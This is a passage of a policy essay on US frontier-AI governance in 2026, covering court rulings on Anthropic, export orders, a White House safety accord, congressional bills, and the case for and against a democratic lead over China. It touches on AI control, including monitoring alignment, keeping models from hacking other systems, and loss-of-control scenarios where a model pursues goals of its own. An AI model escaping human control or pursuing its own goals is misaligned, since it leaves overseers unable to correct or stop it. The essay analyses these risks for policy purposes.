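Two courts disagreed about the designations, partly because Hegseth had used two different laws. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that in August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found one designation to be unlawful retaliation. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors'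 defence work.

In October, 17 former national security officials from both parties asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. They called the security rationale a pretext because the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before formally justifying it. They also warned that the ruling would affect every defence contractor.

The majority's reasoning could affect safety plans well beyond this contract. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He also took seriously the possibility that overly constrained models would shut down during military operations. But the ability to restrict, retrain or shut down a model is one of a developer's basic safety measures. If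 a military customer can treat that ability as a security risk, other developers have a reason to give it up in their contracts.

The Pentagon has a point, since no army wants a supplier that can disable its equipment during a battle. But the dispute shows that a contract gives a developer little protection when the customer wants different terms and can punish a refusal. Because the dispute was about how the military could use Claude, it doesn't prove that the government would refuse to help with filters against biological weapons or with securing model weights.

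### Two interventions over dangerous capabilities

In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, for a different reason, to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer on 12 June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

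The department had lifted the restrictions by 30 June, after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). So the US government already has the means to take a frontier model off the market almost overnight, without a new law or a new agency.

But the order was a poor substitute for regulation. The department cited national security concerns that Goldstein describes as undefined, so other developers could not learn what to do differently. The order restricted who could use the two models but did not stop Anthropic from training better ones. Read literally, it would also have kept foreign safety evaluators from testing the two models.

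The other intervention looks more like a partnership. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit later work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had already told the government about weaknesses their models had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against using their models to develop new attacks.

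In this case, a developer noticed a danger and told the government, and an agency with relevant expertise responded, which is roughly what METR and Google hoped a warning would achieve. But the NSA only requested a pause, on the narrow subject of cryptography. It also has its own interests in cryptography, because it protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. Its request is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a model with misaligned goals.

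### What the White House accord binds

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg signed for their companies, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

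1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. President Trump signed the accord, but the government promised nothing. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. If a company skipped its audit, the others could complain, but the accord would give nobody the power to make it comply. If that company had publicly claimed to comply, it might face a deception complaint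 under existing consumer law.

Under the accord, Google and Meta, which stayed out of the Paris Call, have accepted outside audits. Anthropic's own policy requires outside review only in some cases, so the accord's audit commitment is broader.

The accord's main weakness is that the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designs a filter to stop 60% of dangerous requests and the filter stops 60%, an auditor could approve it. The accord also sets no limits on capability and has no procedure for companies to slow down together. Trump's signature does not change antitrust law, so private plaintiffs could still challenge whatever the companies agree to at their meetings.

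Amodei and Trump's adviser David Sacks disagreed about what the accord had achieved. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei calls it only "a start", while Sacks credits the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for AI safety. The accord's text allows both readings, because it says only that turning the measures into law may make sense "over time".

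### Speed, control and restraint

Over the same period, the administration was mostly trying to speed up AI development. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called for removing regulations and building more infrastructure, though it also prioritised interpretability research and national security assessments, according to *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. The administration's proposal for federal legislation would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

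Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for voluntary access to models before release, according to Quartz. In August, the White House called in the leading companies to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish the result and that smaller labs were unhappy about it. If only some developers have seen the rules, the others can't be confident that everyone is following them.

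| Action | Main purpose | Effect on the pace of frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Speed up | Faster, if it worked |
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Control how the military can use AI | No direct limit |
| Commerce Department's June order | Control who has access | Two models unavailable for 18 days, with no limit on training |
| White House accord | Self-regulation | No limit |
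| NSA's request on cryptography | Slow one line of research | No pause announced |

The state intervened forcefully where it saw a threat to military freedom or national security, but it set no general limit on how fast a company could develop AI. A plan that depends on regulation needs such a limit more than anything else.

### What Anthropic asked Congress to do

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposes regulating developers whose models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would also publish risk reports every six months and report serious safety incidents to the government within 15 days.

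Each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. Companies might choose a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

Anthropic is less definite about who should be able to stop a model. It offers several options for a government agency, which could act if:

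- a developer had not completed or published the required reports
- the evaluator was unqualified or not independent
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, block the release of further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, or forbid it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

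That last restriction would leave a large gap. Suppose a model is in Karnofsky's grey zone, where nobody can show convincingly that the risk is either low or high. If the developer publishes its report on time and a qualified evaluator finds the evidence inconclusive, none of the four conditions applies, and the agency could not act even if its own scientists were worried. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry would require the developer to make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the framework would let it proceed without one. The framework also concentrates on deployment, while Amodei's November principles would let the government block training runs too.

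Anthropic had good reasons to want limits on the agency. The framework came out in the same month as the Commerce Department's order and a few months after the Pentagon's designation. One safeguard it proposes is that no developer should gain or lose for reasons unrelated to its models' risks and test results. But if a rival is careless, Anthropic's own plan can't rely on any power that Anthropic would deny the regulator.

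Anthropic also wants state laws to stay in force unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest proposals, and even then it wants Congress to override them only narrowly. The White House proposes nearly the opposite. Anthropic would also require developers to protect their weights against outsiders and insiders and to test their own defences, and government agencies might join the tests later. That would help, but it falls well short of the assistance Nevo and colleagues think SL5 requires.

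### The bills in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What it adds | Limitation |
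|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | A regulator with power to block models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Release is the trigger, but a model can be dangerous inside the company first |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions by models, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

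The MONITOR Act comes closest to putting the burden of proof on developers. The SAFE AI Act would do more to support a pacing plan, because it could limit the growth of capabilities and let evaluators check that growth.

Congress is unlikely to act quickly. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in November, and Transformer argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong legislation has become much more likely. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

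Even if the SAFE AI Act became law as early as July 2027, most of it would not take effect until January 2029, 26 months after Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. In those 26 months, the company would make more than four years' worth of progress at its earlier rate if it kept up the doubled pace that METR estimated. A safety plan that depends on regulation therefore has to explain what the developer will do without it for at least the next two years. The evaluators in Anthropic's framework could start sooner, within six months of a law's passage.

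### Whether developers want the rules they say they need

Critics object that AI companies call for regulation in public and lobby against it in private. Some evidence supports this. Billy Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI had asked European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as high-risk under the AI Act. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, was calling for global AI regulation by the time the story came out.

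In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. OpenAI argued that regulation should be federal. Anthropic asked for amendments, including much narrower powers for the state to act before any harm had occurred. It then said the improved bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. Two years later, Anthropic was asking for a federal power similar to the state power it had helped to weaken.

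Developers are lobbying more. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000, according to James O'Donnell (2025) in *OpenAI has upped its lobbying efforts nearly sevenfold*. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024. These figures don't show what the companies want, because American lobbying filings list topics and amounts but don't require a company to say which side it took.

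Campaign money is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes what it considers excessive AI rules, started in 2025 with over $100 million pledged by donors, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman in his personal capacity. Brockman has since signed the White House accord and co-written OpenAI's November statement that developers should have to prove their safeguards. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since the group says it wants a single national framework, but there are fair reasons to doubt OpenAI's sincerity. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in November and the pro-safety ones did well.

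The objection is therefore much weaker against Anthropic than against the industry. Anthropic's record since 2024 mostly fits its claim that it needs regulation, though it has sometimes asked for less regulation than its argument implies. But another company's lobbying can still defeat a plan that relies on an industry-wide law. A developer could make its position easy to check by publishing which of the three proposals it supports and every change it has asked legislators to make.

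### Whether a state in charge would race harder

If a government took over, it might be less cautious than the companies. Trump's rejection of a joint slowdown in September is one sign of this. Military planners also tend to see a rival state's success as a disaster, while a company that comes second can still make money.

A state project may also be hard to stop. American scientists built the atomic bomb largely out of fear that Germany would get one first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed and the work continued. Secrecy would make stopping a project even harder, because METR could not publish reviews of a classified programme and employees could not sign open letters about it.

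On the other hand, a single project would end the race among American companies. The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman roughly illustrates the trade-off. Five competing companies can be treated as five teams with an enmity of 0.5, and a national project facing one foreign rival as two teams with an enmity of 1. In the earlier table, the chance of disaster was 20% to 45% for the five companies, depending on what the teams knew about capabilities, and 0% to 42% for the national project and its rival.

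In the model, having fewer competitors helps more than greater hostility hurts. But the advantage is only three percentage points when everyone knows everyone's capabilities, which may be the most realistic case for states with good spies. The values used for hostility are only guesses, and the model leaves out secrecy and the quality of the people in charge.

The chance of disaster is highest, at 60% to 67%, when five teams remain separate and enmity rises to 1. A government could bring this about by persuading companies that they are in a national contest while leaving them to compete with one another, because enmity would rise and the number of teams would stay the same. American policy in 2026 looked more like this than like Aschenbrenner's project.

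## Plans that assume democracies will stay ahead

An American developer that wants to go slowly has to explain what happens if Chinese developers don't. The usual answer is that democracies are far enough ahead to be somewhat cautious, and can stay ahead. Amodei calls the plan based on this assumption the entente strategy (an entente is an understanding between friendly states). Under this strategy, democracies gain a lead by controlling advanced chips and guarding their models, then use part of the lead to make AI safe and the rest to bargain with authoritarian states.

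### How the strategy developed

Amodei proposed the strategy in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as pressure and offer other countries a share in AI's benefits if they joined. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing.

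That version barely discussed using the lead for safety. Amodei added this in January 2026, making the strategy a safety plan as well as a foreign policy. *The Adolescence of Technology* argues that withholding chips could delay autocracies by a few years, giving democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully while still finishing first.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) estimates that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now. In its good scenario for 2028, China does not match that year's new American models until 2029 or 2030. In its bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, companies in both countries rush their releases, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts in any case, but expects them to go best when the American lead is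 large.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei proposed that the coalition's members share chips freely with one another but deny them to adversaries, coordinate their rules on dangerous models, defend one another against hostile AI, and reject AI-powered repression at home. He hopes the coalition would start with like-minded democracies and grow to include, ideally, the whole world. He also wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

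### What other developers assume

OpenAI makes a similar assumption but emphasises speed. In a 2024 Washington Post article, Altman described a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian future for AI, and called for better security, more infrastructure and clearer export rules. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that America's lead was not wide and was narrowing. Its submission focused on widening the lead, such as by building more data centres and overriding state AI laws, rather than on how to use it.

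Hassabis and his Google colleague James Manyika wrote in a February 2025 post that democracies should lead in developing AI. In the same post, they announced new AI principles that no longer ruled out work on weapons.

Zuckerberg disagreed with part of the strategy. In a 2024 letter defending Meta's policy of giving away its model weights, he argued that keeping models closed would not keep them from China, because the weights fit on a thumb drive and most technology companies are easy to steal from. He still wanted America to lead, but through an open ecosystem that moved faster than anyone could copy it. If he was right about theft, the 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's plan would be very hard to keep.

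### What has to be true

The strategy works as a safety plan only if five things are true:

- Democracies have a lead.
- They keep it for as long as they need it.
- They do not lose it through theft or distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model.
- It is long enough for the safety work.
- The people who have the lead choose to spend it on that work.

The last condition gets the least attention. The American company with the lead over China is rarely more than a few months ahead of its domestic rivals. If it is nine months ahead of China but two months ahead of another American company, it can use only two months of that lead for caution before its domestic rival catches up. Amodei argues that common standards and laws should restrain competition within democracies. The strategy therefore depends on domestic pacing, which developers have not yet agreed on.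 It also depends on a government that wants to use the lead for caution, and Trump has rejected a slowdown.

### Export controls

The United States tries to preserve its lead mainly by limiting China's access to computing power. It bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. The United States and its allies also restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips. China cannot get extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and Anthropic wants tighter limits on older deep ultraviolet machines.

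The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap between models. Anthropic cites an analysis predicting that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls.

Anthropic thinks Chinese developers stay close in three main ways besides their own talent:

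- **Smuggling.** US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
- **Foreign data centres.** The controls covered sales of chips but not remote use of them, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models in Southeast Asia on chips they could not have imported.
- **Distillation.** Developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American companies and collect the models' answers as training data.

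On 16 November, the Commerce Department tried to end the remote use of chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a 132-page rule that requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need new licences because chips sent there could be moved elsewhere.

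Enforcement has been weaker. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. So even a government that wants the lead may give up some of it for the sake of trade.

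Critics say the export controls push China to build its own chips and find cleverer ways to train models. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the controls, and that developers need computing power to discover better training methods. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because a developer can copy a method or distil a model without discovering anything itself.

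Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips, and that China is probably many years behind. Even if he is right, the export controls could reduce American influence somewhat in the long run by speeding up China's chip industry. Accepting that risk makes sense if the dangerous period comes within a few years, as Anthropic expects, but much less sense if it comes in fifteen.

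### How large the lead is

Most published estimates put the American lead over China at four to nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In May, Anthropic estimated a lead of "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* attributes the four-month figure to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may push Chinese models up to nine months behind.

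Even the direction of change is in dispute. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3%, the smallest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the bigger problem is that a percentage is hard to convert into time. A 3% gap is a three-month lead if the best American score rises by 1% a month, but a one-year lead if the test is nearly saturated and scores rise by 0.25% a month.

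The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Comparing public models may make the American lead look shorter than it is, because American companies have better models they haven't released, and distilled models can do better on familiar tests than in unfamiliar work. But Mozilla's figure covers only open-weight models, and Anthropic says Chinese developers increasingly keep their best models private, so the best Chinese models may be closer than that figure suggests.

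tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, point out that a safety plan needs a different number, the gap that would exist if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from America through smuggling, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. The homegrown part would keep growing during an American slowdown, but the other part might not.

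### The lead arithmetic

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and needs two years of safety work before it can go further safely. If American developers pause to do this work and Chinese developers advance as fast as the Americans did over the same stretch, China catches up after nine months. The United States would then still have 15 months of safety work left, unless China also slows down.

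Two years is the most extra time Amodei hopes for. Some critics think the work will take much longer, which the table represents as five years. The last column shows the fastest China could advance, as a share of its normal pace, without catching up within two years.

| American lead | One year of safety work | Two years | Five years | China's maximum pace for a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
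| 4 months (Mozilla) | 8 months short | 20 months short | 56 months short | 17% |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average) | 5 months short | 17 months short | 53 months short | 29% |
| 9 months (Ahmed's upper figure) | 3 months short | 15 months short | 51 months short | 38% |
| 12 months (low end of Anthropic's goal) | Just enough | 12 months short | 48 months short | 50% |
| 24 months (high end of Anthropic's goal) | 12 months to spare | Just enough | 36 months short | 100% |

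None of the current estimates of the lead is long enough for even one year of safety work. Anthropic's goal would allow one year and perhaps two, but only by using the whole lead, which would leave democracies nothing to bargain with. If they want to keep six months of a 24-month lead for negotiations, 18 months remain for safety work.

Several things could make the outlook better than the table suggests, including cutting off the American contribution to Chinese progress. If half of that progress depends on American chips and models, and the United States cuts off both when it pauses, China advances at half its normal pace and a nine-month lead lasts 18 months. For the lead to last two years, the American share would have to be about 63%. A pause alone won't cut off this contribution, because Chinese developers could keep distilling American models that are already online. Withholding new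 releases, as Anthropic has begun to do, helps limit what they can distill.

Acceleration could also lengthen the lead. If American developers have been advancing at twice their old pace, as METR estimates Anthropic has, a rival still moving at the old pace would need 18 months to cover the ground they covered in the last nine. Anthropic expects this kind of advantage to compound, with more computing power leading to better methods, and better methods to better models. But Chinese developers also use AI in their research, and once their models can speed it up as much, those developers would need only nine months to cover the same ground.

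The safety work can also start before the pause. If the dangerous level of capability is still six months away at the normal pace, researchers have those six months plus the nine-month lead, or 15 months in all. Starting early adds less time the closer that level is, and Anthropic has already met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

Stealing the leading model's weights removes most of the lead overnight. If the chance of theft is 2% each month, the chance of at least one theft is 17% over nine months and 38% over two years. Nevo and colleagues concluded that no company can yet stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. A long pause gives such an operation more time to succeed.

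The lead is long enough for the steps Amodei has proposed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. Even a four-month lead could cover that delay. The lead is too short if the plan requires a delay of a year or two.

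### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, attacked the strategy in his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he called this a suicide race because if nobody can control the AGI, both sides lose whichever finishes first.

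The argument depends partly on how the strategy affects the chance that people lose control of AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this chance is 20% without the strategy, and that democracies and authoritarian states are otherwise equally likely to end up in charge. With the strategy, democracies end up in charge in 90% of the cases where people keep control, but the chance of losing control may no longer be 20%.

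| | Democracies in charge | Authoritarian states in charge | Nobody in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entente strategy | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Democracies hurry to get ahead | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Democracies get ahead and use the lead for safety | 81% | 9% | 10% |

In the second row, the strategy adds only five points to the chance of a democratic outcome but 30 points to the chance of losing control. In the third row, it is better in every respect. So the dispute is mostly about whether pursuing a lead makes AI development more careful or more hurried. The arithmetic about the lead supports Tegmark's position, because a lead too short for the safety work brings the plan closer to the second row.

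In a passage Lifland quotes from the November essay, Amodei replies that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and that he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." He accepts Tegmark's reasoning and rejects only his premise, but he does not say what evidence would change his mind. If Anthropic did stop, it would have to quickly secure the international agreement that the strategy had put off.

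Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take less care. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These are good reasons to worry about misuse of Chinese models, but weaker evidence about loss of control, since a model that refuses to help criminals may still pursue goals of its own.

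Tegmark proposes instead that the United States and China each ban AI that they cannot control, while continuing to build AI tools that they can. He thinks they would do so out of self-interest, because neither government wants to lose power to a machine. The two governments would then need to trust each other much less, but only if both can tell which systems are uncontrollable. A government that wrongly believes it can control its own system has no selfish reason to ban it.

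### Lifland's objection

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei relies too much on slowing down within the United States. He doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even if AI speeds up safety research. He thinks making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, and the lead over China is "nowhere near that long". He therefore sees an international agreement as probably necessary for the United States, rather than a bonus.

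Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume research only if negotiation failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

A supporter of the entente strategy can answer that the pause would shrink the lead before anyone knows whether the pause has worked. Six months of failed talks would cut a nine-month lead to three. Lifland could reply that even nine months is far too short for the work he thinks is necessary, so losing six months matters less than it seems.

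They also disagree about how to persuade Beijing. Anthropic expects a large lead to give America leverage, while Lifland hopes visible restraint will make the offer believable. The history of nuclear weapons partly supports Lifland. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit their strategic missiles in 1972, when they were roughly equal. A weaker state may suspect that an agreement will keep it weaker. But this is only one rivalry, and the Soviet Union was willing to agree only after it had built a large arsenal.

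### Hendrycks's objection

The strategy may also be unstable while it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would sabotage any state that came close to dominating the world through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

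Hendrycks and his co-authors reason that a state's project to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. The leading state could use a superintelligence it controls to disarm everyone else, and losing control of one would endanger everyone. A rival that expects either outcome would rather stop the project. It could begin with spying, then covertly sabotage training runs and launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

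On this view, a larger lead gives a rival a stronger reason to attack. A Chinese general who took Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen seriously would not wait until China was three years behind. A projected 24-month lead could end after 12 months if an attack wrecked a data centre or started a war.

Supporters of the strategy have two replies. The first is that the coalition would deter an attack. Amodei's plan includes mutual defence, and Anthropic expects an overwhelming advantage in AI to deter aggression. But deterrence works better once the coalition has that advantage, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the attack while the coalition is still gaining it. The second reply, Amodei's offer of membership, is better because a rival that expects to share the benefits has less reason to fear the result. But members would have to give up AI-powered repression, and China's leaders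 may regard that as a threat to their rule.

It is also doubtful that rivals could reliably sabotage a project. They may not know when it is close to success, developers can spread their work across many sites, and bombing a data centre in the United States could start a nuclear war. These doubts make deterrence less dependable, though an attack remains possible. Hendrycks and his co-authors support export controls as a way to keep dangerous AI from spreading, so the objection is not an argument against those controls.

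In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, when all competitors know one another's capabilities, doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety, up to the maximum. This supports Anthropic's view that a close race is dangerous. But if the methods used to double the lead also double the enmity between competitors, safety does not improve.

### What China says it wants

China's government has stated two aims that are hard to reconcile. Its 2017 national plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Since then, the government has also presented itself as a supporter of international rules. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation and warned against letting AI become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

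Xi has been more open to safety measures than Trump in their meetings this year. In September, he said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In November, he urged the two countries to work together on AI's security risks, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

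These statements do not show that China would slow down. The country that is behind has more to gain from rules that restrain the leader, so Xi would have a reason to say such things even if he intended to catch up. As with the company leaders' promises, an action that required some sacrifice would be better evidence. China could, for example, require its developers to publish safety evaluations or let foreign experts test their models. But the statements are a reason not to assume that China would refuse, and the United States could test them with a specific offer.

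### What the two countries have agreed

At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Stan notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the White House did not define an incident. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, still calls the technology AI.

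Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent later described plans to share testing methods.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which said only that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails" for AI but said they "didn't get into the definition".

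The United States had announced its new chip rule three days earlier, so pressure on chips did not stop the two sides from talking. This gives the entente strategy a little support, though the pressure did not produce much of an agreement.

Nothing the governments have announced would slow China down, as calculations of the democracies' lead require. They have set no limits on training or the pace of development, and they have no inspections or common test for dangerous models. The White House seems unlikely to seek such limits soon. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

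The incident channel could still keep an accident from becoming a conflict, but the two governments have left out details it needs to work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, what they would have to report, or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right that both countries will be watching for sabotage, that mistake becomes more likely as the race gets closer.

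## Plans for the case where coordination fails

A developer whose safety plan depends on cooperation should explain what it will do without it. Developers have written little about this. Most of the detailed proposals come from outsiders, who disagree about whether there is any acceptable way to continue developing AI in that case.

### Plan A: a slowdown that both sides can check

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described, year by year, how the two countries could hold back superintelligence until 2040. It calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Axios' *First look* (2026), lead author Thomas Larsen says he wants the most dangerous stretch of development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

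In the scenario, an American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Both countries declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause new training runs while they install devices that check what the chips are doing. When research resumes, companies have to publish how they train their models, and developers in many countries catch up with the leaders.

Plan A includes a fallback in case the deal collapses. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, says countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so a new race might start with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power and go much faster than the old one. The plan is for each country to put its new data centres where its rival can easily destroy them. The United States would build in Mongolia and China in Canada.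 If the deal broke down, both would lose the extra computing power, ideally without any deaths.

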